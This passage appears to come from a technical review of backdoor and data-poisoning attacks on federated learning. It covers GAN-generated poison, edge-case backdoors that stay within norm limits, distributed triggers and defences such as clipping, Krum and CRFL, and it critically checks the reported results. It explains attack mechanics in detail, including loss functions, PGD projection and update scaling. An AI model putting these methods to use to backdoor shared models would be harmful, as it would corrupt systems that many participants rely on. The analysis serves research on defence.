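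According to the abstract, the global model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the poisoning task and the main task. A main-task accuracy of 80% could reveal the attack on MNIST, where it would be a conspicuous drop, but might not on CIFAR-10, where some of the unattacked models described earlier did no better.

Three of the five researchers returned to the idea in *PoisonGAN* (2021). Its generation procedure, Data_Gen, uses the global model's parameters, updated each round, to regenerate samples of the data the attacker is interested in. The attacker can then flip the labels of these samples or use them for a backdoor. According to the abstract, Data_Gen makes the attack more practical by reducing what the attacker needs in advance. The abstract describes both the label-flipping and backdoor attacks as effective but gives no figures.

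Wei Sun's group, whose own attack is described below, later re-tested PoisonGAN and found that it mostly added little to plain label flipping. The gradient formula for flipped labels suggests why. A falsely labelled generated image of an airplane does as much damage as a real one if its features are the same, but if they differ somewhat, it does less damage to the model's classification of real airplanes.

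A generator is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who cannot get real examples. Researchers usually run experiments on photographs that anyone can download, such as dogs or airplanes, where an attacker has little reason to use a GAN. The reason is stronger for images that institutions keep private, such as scans of a rare disease held by two of the hospitals in a federation.

*Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Scheme Based on Generative Adversarial Network* proposes Bac_GAN, in which a GAN implants the trigger in clean pictures the attacker already has. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead describes an attack meant to poison a federated model without any data.

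### Vague pictures with their original labels

VagueGAN, first presented in 2023, is an untargeted attack that lowers the quality of the pictures and leaves their labels unchanged. Wei Sun and colleagues describe a fuller version and a defence in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024).

An ordinary GAN trains its generator to make pictures as realistic as possible. VagueGAN adds a suppression factor to the objective that weakens the competition between the generator and the discriminator. The generator then produces pictures that still look roughly like their class but contain harmful noise. A malicious client trains on these pictures with the class's original label.

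The attacker uses the suppression factor to trade off damage against stealth. Nearly realistic pictures make the client's update resemble an honest one, but the update does little harm because a good picture with a correct label is good training data. Very vague pictures make the update more damaging but also make it stand out more. The factor gives the attacker finer control than label flipping, where each label is either true or false and the attacker can adjust only how many to change.

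Real photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, and a GAN usually reproduces only part of that variety. Wei Sun's group found that this makes GAN outputs, and the models trained on them, unusually consistent. Their Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) uses this consistency to identify poisoned data or models, and they report that it does so better than the other defences they tried.

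The MCD paper acknowledges that the method relies on the attacker reusing the same GAN. An attacker could train several generators and switch between them, though this would take more computing. Like FoolsGold, MCD is incompatible with secure aggregation. FLDetector uses consistency to identify honest clients, so a client that trains on the same generator's output in every round might score very well.

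### A generator that flips labels by itself

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, March 2026) combines both approaches by changing the pictures and the labels together. It uses a conditional GAN, in which the discriminator also receives the label and checks whether the picture is real and matches the label.

The attacker trains this discriminator on deliberately mismatched pairs. Let s be the source class and t the target class. The discriminator minimises

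L_D = −E[log D(x_i | y_i)] − E[log D(x_s | t)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z | t) | t))].

The first term teaches it to accept real pictures x_i from every class except s under their correct labels y_i. The second teaches it to accept real source-class pictures x_s under the target label, which is the false association that the attacker wants. The third teaches it to reject generated pictures under the target label. The generator receives only the label t and minimises

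L_G = −E[log D(G(z | t) | t)].

The easiest way to satisfy this discriminator is to produce source-class pictures whenever the request is for the target class. If s is "rust" and t is "corrosion", the generator learns to answer a request for corrosion with rust. Its output therefore comes with the false label attached, and the attacker does not have to relabel anything. (The paper's pseudo-code has the generator minimise −log(1 − D) instead. This would train it to produce pictures that the discriminator recognises as fake, so it is presumably a slip.)

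The first term includes genuine target-class pictures, so as a side effect the discriminator also learns to accept these under the label t. The pseudo-code draws as many source pictures as pictures from all other classes combined. With six evenly represented classes, the discriminator therefore receives one genuine target picture under the label t for every five mislabelled source pictures. By this calculation, about one in six of an ideal generator's pictures would show the target class and be correctly labelled, which would make the poison slightly weaker and less conspicuous.

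In Liu and colleagues' PoiCGAN, the attacker trains its own discriminator on real pictures from the malicious clients, including some from the source class, whereas Hitaj and colleagues use the global model as the discriminator. PoiCGAN therefore still needs source pictures, though fewer than ordinary label flipping does.

The attack's advantage has to come from the differences between generated and real pictures, and one experiment supports this. On photographs of material textures, the attack success rate first rose and then fell as the GAN trained for longer. When the GAN had trained for too few rounds, its pictures had hardly any source-class features for the model to connect with the target label. With too much training, they became nearly identical to real source pictures, and the attack turned into ordinary label flipping. Two hundred rounds worked best, with a success rate of 80%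 and main-task accuracy close to 90%.

### How well PoiCGAN worked

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of industrial images, all 128 by 128 pixels. NEU-CLS shows six kinds of defects on steel surfaces, InsPLAD-fault shows four kinds of faults on power lines, and Kylberg shows textures such as wood, stone and fabric. The federation had 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and the server selected ten per round for 200 rounds. From round 50 onward, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. They did not scale their updates, because scaling raised the attack's success rate but lowered main-task accuracy too much.

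The comparison covered three earlier attacks: label flipping from Tolpegin and colleagues, alternating minimisation from Bhagoji and colleagues, and the attacking-distance-aware attack (ADA). ADA uses gradients from the last layer to find a target class that is easy to reach from the source class.

The abstract of the PoiCGAN paper claims an attack success rate "83.97% higher than baseline methods", but the results section gives 83.97% as PoiCGAN's own average success rate. That is 15.57 to 30.8 points above the other attacks, which therefore averaged between about 53% and 68%. A gain of 84 points over any of them would put the success rate above 100%.

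PoiCGAN lowered average main-task accuracy by 8.87 points, from 94.0% to 85.13%, while the other attacks lowered it by more than 20. Label flipping had reduced the accuracy of Tolpegin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model far less at the same share of malicious clients, possibly because the PoiCGAN experiments used fewer classes and had clients that trained only on poisoned pictures. Errors in the source class alone could explain PoiCGAN's drop, since misclassifying 84% of one class in six lowers accuracy by up to 14 points. A server that tests each class separately would still detect these errors.

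Liu and colleagues also measured how well the malicious models blend in. They used principal component analysis to reduce each client's model to two numbers, then scored each attack by the inverse of the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line pictures, PoiCGAN scored 375 and the other attacks scored 58 to 67, so its average malicious model was about six times closer to the average honest one. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it appears, because two groups with nearly the same average can still differ in spread, and reducing the models to two dimensions discards variation in other directions. The output-node check that Tolpegin and colleagues proposed might still separate the two groups.

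Three defences were then tested against all four attacks, each on a single dataset. RLR adjusts the server's learning rate according to the direction and size of the clients' updates. FLAME clusters the updates, limits their size and adds noise. The table shows percentages.

| | FLAME, power lines | RLR, steel | Krum, textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, label flipping | 8.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Success, alternating minimisation | 13.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
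| Success, ADA | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Success, PoiCGAN | 56.5 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy, PoiCGAN | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.8 |
| Accuracy, no attack or defence | 88.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 |

PoiCGAN beat the other attacks under every defence. But under RLR it left the model with the lowest main-task accuracy of the four attacks, 17 points below that of an unattacked model, and an operator who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop. Each defence was tested on only one dataset, so FLAME could have done better than Krum either because it is the better defence or because the power-line dataset is harder to attack.

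The test sets were also small. The success rates on power lines correspond to 2, 3 and 13 pictures out of 23, and the others are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 test pictures. At these sizes, one picture changes the success rate by four or five percentage points. The gap between 13 and 3 pictures is probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, a share that favoured the attacker. Each round used ten clients, so on average four were malicious, one more than Krum's proof allows. It is hard to imagine eight of 20 factories in a federation colluding, and plain label flipping already does severe damage at that share. Liu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate falls as the share of malicious clients shrinks, so their main results are weak evidence of what one dishonest member could do.

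### What a generator cannot copy

A generator that learns from a classifier produces typical examples of a class. These are of little use to an attacker who wants to recover private training data, unless the class is a single person. They suit label flipping, because the attacker wants the model to misclassify a whole class, such as airplanes. They help little with a semantic backdoor, such as one that makes the model classify cars with a racing stripe as birds. The global model has a class for cars but none for striped cars, so its output can't guide the generator toward stripes. The attacker would still have to find photographs of striped cars or paint the stripes on.

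The generator produces worse examples, even typical ones, when a class is more varied. Handwritten 3s look much alike, but pictures of horses differ in pose and background. The generator also depends on how good the global model is. Hitaj and colleagues got noisier faces when participants shared few parameters and the model's accuracy stayed low. Early rounds of training cause the same problem because the global model is still inaccurate. An attacker who can wait loses little, since backdoors inserted late also last longer.

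Frequent participation is harder to arrange. The attack by Hitaj and colleagues uses a series of improving models. A hospital that takes part in every round receives all of them, but a phone that takes part once receives only one. The phone can train a generator against that model with no time limit, but this is close to the situation in which model inversion failed. The server would also have to select the phone again before it could submit the poison. The attack therefore suits cross-silo federations much better than cross-device ones.

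The published tests also used small, simple pictures, many of them greyscale: digits of 32 by 32 pixels, faces of 64 by 64, and industrial surfaces of 128 by 128. Hitaj and colleagues expected the method to extend in principle to audio and medical records. Google's and Apple's keyboards learn from text, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

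## The dispute over norm limits and rare inputs (2019 to 2021)

Model replacement needs an update many times longer than an honest one, so a server could defend against it by shrinking every long update to a fixed limit. Sun and colleagues tested this defense, called norm clipping, in a 2019 workshop paper and reported that, with a little noise, it stops scaled backdoors and hardly lowers the model's accuracy. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied that an attacker can stay within the limit and still succeed by targeting inputs that honest clients rarely have.

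### Why clipping cancels the scaling

Suppose a malicious client trains an update u and multiplies it by γ. If the result is longer than the limit M, the server multiplies it by M/(γ‖u‖), which gives

γu · M/(γ‖u‖) = M · u/‖u‖.

The factor γ no longer matters, because clipping reduces the update's length to M however much the attacker scales it up, and averaging then dilutes it like any other update. With 30 clients of equal weight, a server learning rate of 1 and a limit of M = 3, one attacker can move the global model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. The attacker can therefore replace the global model in one step only if the backdoored model is within 0.1 of it.

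Sun and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows the norm limit, M. This attacker trains the backdoored model to stay within M/30 of the global model, then multiplies the change by 30, so the submitted update falls just within the limit.

### The test on handwritten digits

The experiments used EMNIST digits from 3,383 writers, with about 100 images per writer. Each writer was one client, so the data were naturally non-IID. The server drew 30 clients per round, and each trained a small convolutional network for five passes over its own digits.

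The attacker picked several writers and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s, though it could still read other people's 7s correctly. Honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s. Sun and colleagues count each targeted writer as one backdoor task, because each has different handwriting. Most tests used 30 tasks, or about 300 images.

Sun and colleagues compared two shares of malicious clients, 3.3% and 0.33% (about 112 and 11 writers). In the main tests, one attacker took part in every round or in every tenth round. Drawing the attackers at random gave similar but slightly weaker attacks. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients, and they conclude that it declines once the share falls below 1%. The 1% figure is only a rough estimate, because they tested just one share above it and one below.

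The attack's success rate also fell as the number of backdoor tasks rose from 10 to 50. It is harder to train a fixed-size network on many exceptions without making it worse at its main task, and honest clients who hold more of the targeted digits correct more of the damage.

With an attacker in every round, a norm limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so this limit left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding Gaussian noise to every weight weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise is unclear because 0.025 is the variance in the text but the standard deviation in a figure legend, which would mean about six times less noise.

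Sun and colleagues show their success rates only as curves. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) gives figures from a later reproduction. On EMNIST without a defense, the backdoor's success rate reached about 88% after 300 rounds, while main-task accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. A norm limit of 5 with added noise cut the backdoor's success rate to 16% and left main-task accuracy almost unchanged.

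The defence did much worse on text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets classified as positive or negative, a limit of 15 reduced success to about 43%, and adding noise reduced it to about 35%. These results help reconcile the claim with the earlier finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor made their word predictor much less accurate.

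The noise is far too weak to protect anyone's privacy, so Sun and colleagues call it "weak" differential privacy. Noise strong enough to protect privacy lowers accuracy more. In the reproduction, a version that gave every EMNIST client a formal privacy guarantee reduced main-task accuracy to 62%.

Clipping also has to be applied to each update before the server adds them up. Under secure aggregation the server cannot see individual updates, so it cannot clip them, and a malicious client would not clip its own update voluntarily. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its hidden update is within the norm limit. Sun and colleagues named such proofs as a possible solution but considered an efficient version an open research problem.

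### Inputs from the tail of the data

Honest clients in this test could repair the damage because they had correctly labelled copies of the attacked digits. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to remove that advantage. They define an edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which every input x satisfies

P(x) ≤ p, for a small p > 0,

where P(x) is the probability of meeting x in the data. The labels can be anything the attacker likes. The definition leaves out inputs with probability zero, such as pictures of a completely different kind, because a server can detect those more easily.

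On CIFAR-10, the inputs were photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". The researchers downloaded 245 photographs, shrank them to the dataset's format, and used 196 for training and 49 for testing, along with rotated copies. CIFAR-10 contains many airplanes but none in that airline's colours. The text example used tweets praising the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the attacker labelled as negative. The researchers used 200 of these tweets for training and 120 for testing.

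| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10 | Southwest planes | Truck |
| EMNIST | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | A random class |
| Sentiment140 | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 100 or 10 (the paper gives both) | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word |

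To check whether candidate inputs are rare enough, an attacker can pass ordinary examples through a trained network, record the features its last layers extract, and fit a mixture of bell curves to those features, with one curve per class. The mixture assigns a probability density to any new input. The Swedish digits had far lower densities than ordinary digits.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses semantic backdoors of the kind that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced with striped cars. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what was new about them and found the definition loose, since almost any images from another dataset would also have a low density. The paper is new mainly in deliberately choosing rare inputs and testing how much their rarity matters.

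In one test, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the edge-case examples with correct labels. On all five datasets, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half of them and honest clients held the other half. Both sides therefore found that correctly labeled examples on honest clients weaken a backdoor. They disagree about whether an attacker can find inputs for which honest clients have few such examples.

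### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker in *Attack of the Tails* can change only the client's data. This attacker mixes edge-case examples with ordinary ones, using more edge cases than ordinary examples, and runs the prescribed training. The attack is weak if the mixture has too few edge cases. In some tests it was also weak when the dataset contained only edge cases, and such a dataset makes the update longer and easier to reject.

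A stronger attacker also controls the training program and uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to keep its local model within a distance δ of the global model w.

1. The attacker trains on the mixed data for several steps, which produces a model v.
2. If v is further than δ from w, the attacker replaces it with w + δ · (v − w)/‖v − w‖, the nearest model within the permitted distance.
3. The attacker continues training from there, repeats the cycle, and submits the last model within the limit.

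For example, if v is 3 away and δ is 2, step 2 keeps two thirds of the change. If an attacker trained without a limit and let the server shrink the update, the shrinking might remove the backdoor. PGD applies the limit during training, so the model can adapt to it. On CIFAR-10, applying step 2 once every ten training steps worked better than applying it after each one.

The strongest attacker combines PGD with model replacement. It stays so close to the global model during training that its update can remain within the server's norm limit even after scaling. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trained within a distance of 0.1 of the global model, and the server's limit was 2. With ten clients of equal weight, scaling the update by ten gives it a length of 1.

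Clipping limits how far each of the three attackers can move the global model in a round. With a limit of 2 and ten clients of equal weight, one attacker can move it by at most 0.2. But 50 such moves in the same direction add up to 10 if honest training does not undo them, and it is unlikely to do so when the honest clients have no pictures of Southwest planes.

### Results against the defences

Wang and colleagues tested five defences with one attacker in every tenth round. In one defence, the server limited updates to a length of 2 on the two image tasks and 1.5 on the tweets. Another added weak noise to the global model. The other three were Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, which combines updates using an approximate geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Wang and colleagues also plot their success rates as curves, and the table summarises the conclusions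 they draw from these curves for photographs and tweets.

| Defence | Attacker changes only the data | Attacker uses PGD with a well-chosen distance |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| RFA | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds, helped by Krum |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on photographs, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds |

Krum helped the PGD attacker by selecting the malicious model outright, as it had in the earlier tests of model replacement. To pass Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA on photographs, the attacker had to choose a smaller distance than the one used against clipping and reduce it from round to round. This takes some knowledge of the defence and of how much honest updates vary.

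The results for noise are less clear. Wang and colleagues list defences based on differential privacy among the ones their attacks withstand, but they also report that enough noise stops the backdoor while reducing accuracy. The reviewer who questioned the attack's novelty wondered whether the noise defence had the right settings, since it barely changed main-task accuracy. Another reviewer asked why the experiments left out the median and the trimmed mean.

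The attacks worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of the clients, and even very infrequent attacks built up the backdoor if training lasted long enough. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is one client out of 200. In the Reddit federation it is 400 clients, and among ten million phones, which Sun and colleagues consider a realistic size for mobile devices, it would be 50,000. The experiments also began with models that had already learned their main task, such as a CIFAR-10 network with 77.7% accuracy, which favours the attacker because backdoors inserted late in training last longer.

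Sun and colleagues had asked whether the size of the network matters, and Wang's group found that it does. The wider the image classifier was, the easier it was to backdoor, and the same held for the tweet classifier. But using a smaller network as a defence also worsens performance on the main task.

On a web page about the paper, one co-author writes that "we finally conclude the saga". Wang and colleagues are more careful in the published version, where they say they do not claim to defeat every defence and leave open whether any defence can stop their attacks.

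### Honest clients who look like attackers

Wang and colleagues tested how often defences reject honest clients with unusual data. They divided the photographs of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted whose updates the server used. Krum never selected a client that had these photographs, honest or not. Multi-Krum selected honest clients with the photographs only when several of them took part in the same round.

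In a second experiment, 90 clients held equal random shares of CIFAR-10 and took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. The researchers measured fairness as the model's accuracy on the worst-served client's data divided by its accuracy on the best-served client's, so 1 means equal accuracy for every client. Krum kept out the backdoor, but it also excluded the client with the WOW planes, and the model classified those planes badly. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor got in.

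The example is extreme because the WOW planes made up more than half of that client's data (an equal share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is about 556) and because Krum discards 89 of 90 updates whatever they contain. But the problem also appeared with the weak-noise defence. As the researchers increased the noise, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary images.

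Clipping is gentler because it shortens an update without changing its direction, but it can also affect clients unequally. In the first round on CIFAR-10, clients with more data tended to produce longer updates, so a tight limit would shorten their updates the most.

Wang and colleagues expect edge-case failures to affect small groups, such as people in ethnic dress or with handwriting uncommon in the United States. An attacker can imitate these groups' updates if the server accepts them, but if the server rejects them, the model may fail on the groups' data even without an attack.

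### Limiting the model instead of the updates

A server can also apply limits to the global model itself. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) does this after training. Clients report which neurons their data seldom activate, and the server removes the least active ones, then limits extreme weights. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the success of pixel-pattern backdoors from 99.7% to 1.9% and reduced accuracy by 5.5%. Removing neurons was not enough by itself. It eliminated a backdoor that turned 9s into 1s but not one that turned 9s into 5s, because the second backdoor shared neurons with ordinary digits.

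An experimental result covers only the attacks tested. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead proves that no attack within stated bounds can change a prediction. The method applies during both training and prediction.

1. After averaging in each round, the server shrinks the whole vector of global weights to a maximum length ρ.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and sends out the result. In the last round it only shrinks the weights.
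3. To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 copies of the final model with fresh noise in each, lets every copy vote, and returns the class with the most votes.
4. It calculates a certified radius for that input from the vote shares, or abstains if the vote is too close.

The guarantee applies to one test input at a time. If the attackers changed their training examples by less than the radius, the vote gives the same class as it would have after training on unmodified data, though that class may still be wrong. The noise makes the proof possible because training with or without the attack then produces a distribution of possible weights instead of a single model. The two distributions overlap, so a class with a clear majority in one must also win in the other.

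For R identical attackers who all strike in the same single round, the formula in the paper reduces to

radius = σ/(R · L · a · γ · τ · η · q) · √(A/(2Π)).

Here a is each attacker's weight in the average, γ the scaling factor, τ the number of local training steps, η the client's learning rate and q the share of backdoored examples. L measures how much the gradient changes when the data changes, A grows with the lead of the winning class, and Π is a product over the later rounds that is at most 1.

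The default MNIST test has one attacker among 20 clients, a scaling factor of 10, 30 local steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and 5% backdoored examples. With σ = 0.01 and a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 copies gives a radius of only about 2, because the server has to allow for chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white has a length of 1, and changing four has a length of 2. The 5-by-5 bright square that Baruch and colleagues used could have a length of 5, while the triggers in the CRFL experiments had a length of 0.1.

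A second attacker halves CRFL's radius. The default tests covered one attacker among 20 clients on MNIST and on a set of loan records, and one among 50 on EMNIST. Doubling the scaling factor also halves the radius. CRFL clips the global model but not the individual updates, so it doesn't limit an attacker to a factor of 10, and a factor of 1,000 would shrink the radius from 1.3 to 0.013. A server would have to clip the updates as well to prevent this.

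The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and the experiments used logistic regression, a model with a single layer. Xie, Chen and colleagues calculate L only for changes to the input, so the radius in their experiments does not account for the false label. This is a serious gap because the false label causes most of the damage in the gradient formula for flipped labels.

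More noise during training certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy, whereas noise in the final vote barely reduces it. In theory, many honest rounds after the attack make Π approach zero and the radius grow without limit. But with the default settings, ρ is at least 200 times σ, and Π stays almost equal to 1. Π would shrink noticeably only if σ were about half of ρ. The MNIST classifier has roughly 7,850 weights, so the combined noise would then be about 44 times as long as the weight vector, and the model would be useless.

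Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest the proof could also cover edge-case attacks if one treats the whole image as the attacker's change. But swapping an ordinary digit for one from a Swedish church record alters far more than four pixels, so a radius of 2 gives no protection against such a swap.

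## Triggers split among attackers and triggers found by optimisation (2020 to 2026)

Edge-case attackers search for inputs that honest clients rarely hold, while other attackers work on the trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a pixel pattern into pieces and gave each malicious client one piece to train on. Later attackers computed the pattern by optimisation, or used an image editor to add an everyday object to their photographs.

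### One pattern, four clients

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits an ordinary pixel trigger among several malicious clients. In the image tests, the trigger was four short bars close together in the upper left corner. Each of four malicious clients added one bar to some of its training images and labelled them as the target class. The attacker then showed the averaged model images with all four bars. No client had trained on that combination, but Xie and colleagues found that the model assigned these images to the target class more often than images with any single bar.

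The experiments tested the attack on three image datasets and a set of loan records. In the image tests, four of the 100 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. For comparison, a single malicious client trained on the full trigger pattern.

When the attackers took part in every round, the split trigger always had the higher success rate. In a second test, each attacker submitted one scaled update, as in model replacement. The scaling factor was 100, the server's learning rate was 0.1 and ten clients took part, so each malicious update reached the global model at full strength (100 × 0.1/10 = 1). Both attacks succeeded at first, but the split backdoor faded more slowly. On MNIST, its success rate was still 89% after 50 rounds, against 21% for the lone attacker.

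Xie and colleagues also reported that the split trigger did better against two defences, FoolsGold and the geometric-median rule RFA. They argue that a small piece is less conspicuous than the whole pattern and gets past such rules more easily.

To make the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels. Suppose each bar has 4 pixels and every attacker marks 20 images in a batch. The lone attacker, using all four bars, alters 20 × 16 = 320 pixels, and four attackers with one bar each alter 4 × 20 × 4 = 320. But the four attackers mark 80 images instead of 20 and submit four updates instead of one. In the single-shot test on MNIST, the four attackers submitted scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the lone attacker submitted one in round 18. A footnote mentions that several clients could also share the full trigger, but the main comparison does not include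 such a group.

### Separating the split from the extra attackers

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review paper), Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) asked how much of DBA's advantage came from splitting the trigger and how much from having more attackers. They searched the literature up to 5 November 2026 and found 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together. Many of these attacks extend DBA. FCBA, for example, gives each of 14 clients a different combination of one, two or three of the trigger's four pieces. Other attacks split a pattern in a graph or in time.

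None of the 19 studies compared a split trigger with the full trigger when the same attackers used both. Twelve did not report how long the backdoor lasted once only honest clients were training.

Lian and colleagues also examined 15 papers from 2021 to 2025 that use DBA as a baseline, 11 on defences and 4 on attacks. Four of the 15 do not report how many clients carried out DBA, and none tested whether single pieces of the trigger still worked. Lian and colleagues picked the sample by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

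They then ran their own experiments, 875 training runs in all (a total that appears to include 20 runs that did not finish). The core of the design is three versions of the same attack:

- One attacker trains on the full trigger.
- Four attackers train on the full trigger.
- Four attackers train on one piece each.

The clients, their data and the order in which the server selects clients stay the same throughout. Comparing one attacker with four who all use the full trigger shows the effect of adding attackers. Comparing those four with four who each use a piece of the trigger shows the effect of splitting it.

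In the main tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, and the clients held non-IID data. The attackers could take part for 200 rounds and did not scale their updates. Only honest clients took part in the next 100 rounds. The table shows the change in attack success rate in percentage points, averaged over five repetitions. CNN is a small convolutional network, MLP is a simpler network without convolutions, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are larger convolutional networks.

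| Dataset and network | Adding attackers, end of attack | Adding attackers, 100 rounds later | Splitting, end of attack | Splitting, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | +12.6 | +15.9 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| MNIST, CNN | +50.5 | +48.9 | −56.1 | −38.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | +33.9 | +33.8 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | +64.6 | +60.3 | −53.8 | −54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +35.5 | +36.0 | −0.6 | −9.6 |
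| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | +34.8 | +37.1 | −5.7 | −16.5 |

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of every configuration, including later tests with road signs and with 14 attackers. Average gains ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points.

The large losses from splitting on the two small CNNs are mostly due to tuning. Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of malicious training to suit the full trigger, which on these networks meant only two passes over the data per round. With so little training, the models often failed to learn the split backdoor. They later tried two, four and six passes for each version. Both did best with six, and the split trigger then scored 0.8 to 8.7 points higher. Wherever both versions had the same chance to be tuned, splitting changed the average success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

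FCBA's more elaborate split also added little. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, 14 attackers using the full trigger had a success rate 58.2 points higher than one attacker. Giving the 14 attackers different combinations of trigger pieces added another 9.1 points.

Lian and colleagues also repeated DBA's single-shot test on CIFAR-10, with the same effective scaling but some different training settings. The original finding held up. A hundred rounds after the last malicious update, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of a lone attacker who had submitted one update. But four attackers who each used the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that lone attacker. A single attacker who submitted the full trigger four times finished only 6.1 points behind those four, and ahead of the four who had split the trigger. DBA's reported persistence therefore came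 mainly from submitting four scaled updates instead of one.

### Pieces that work alone

Lian and colleagues tested whether the model learns to recognise the combined pattern, as the attack's design suggests, by trying all 15 combinations of the four pieces on each model. In models trained on the pieces, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger.

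In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces of a trigger, one piece alone activated the backdoor on at least 80% of images. By the researchers' strict definition, no model needed all four pieces.

This result follows from the training data. A client with one bar trains the network to react to that bar alone, and no client's data train it to require the other three. A client with the full trigger always shows the bars together, so the network can rely on the whole pattern. The finding is compatible with what Xie and colleagues observed, because in models trained on pieces, the full trigger still beat the best single piece by a median of 13.2 points.

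Overlapping pieces made the backdoor last longer. When each client trained on two neighbouring bars, the success rate on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with one bar per client. This success rate was about as high as with the full trigger, which alters twice as many pixels.

Since single pieces of the trigger work on their own, a defence could remove the model's response to the full pattern but leave a smaller trigger working. Lian and colleagues tested three ways of repairing a finished model with 100 clean images. Pruning neurons and retraining on clean images both left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, weakened both the full trigger and the single pieces, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. No repaired model still responded to a single piece after it had stopped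 responding to the full trigger.

### Moving the pieces apart

Splitting the trigger did help on several networks when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points lower than the full trigger's with DBA's compact layout. It was 3.8 points higher with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners raised the full trigger's success rate by only 2.3 points but the split trigger's by 28.5.

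The corner layout also gave the split trigger an advantage on VGG-11 (10.0 points), greyscale CIFAR-10 (18.5) and road signs (2.6). The split backdoor was also harder to remove. After Neural Cleanse, it still worked on 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 35.4% for the full trigger in the same corners.

Lian and colleagues do not determine the cause. Moving the bars to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. On the small CNNs, the attacker lost about 63 points by splitting the trigger in the corner layout. Lian and colleagues did not repeat that test with more malicious training, which had removed the loss in the compact layout.

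Their tests did not support the claim that splitting the trigger makes an attack stealthier. On CIFAR-10, the defences Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust limited the attack success rate to between 9.4% and 27.7% for the full trigger and between 3.0% and 8.8% for the split trigger. The defences also accepted the split updates slightly less often.

However, Lian and colleagues did not test RFA or FoolsGold, the defences in the original claim. Splitting the trigger might still help against FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, because four clients with different pieces may send less similar updates than four with the same trigger.

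The experiments cover pixel patches in image classification, mostly under federated averaging. They do not cover text, natural features or triggers that an attacker optimises. Each configuration had five repetitions, and even when all five agree in direction, a sign test gives p = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests and the repeat of DBA's experiment after seeing the main results, and they call these tests exploratory. The evidence for the effect of adding attackers is stronger, because the effect appeared in every configuration.

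### A trigger prepared for unlearning

An attacker can also let an optimiser choose the trigger's pixels. The simplest way is to look for the pattern δ that minimises

E[L(x ⊕ δ, t; θ)].

Here x ⊕ δ is an image x with the pattern δ added, t is the target class and θ is the current global model. L is the classification loss, and E is the average over the malicious client's images.

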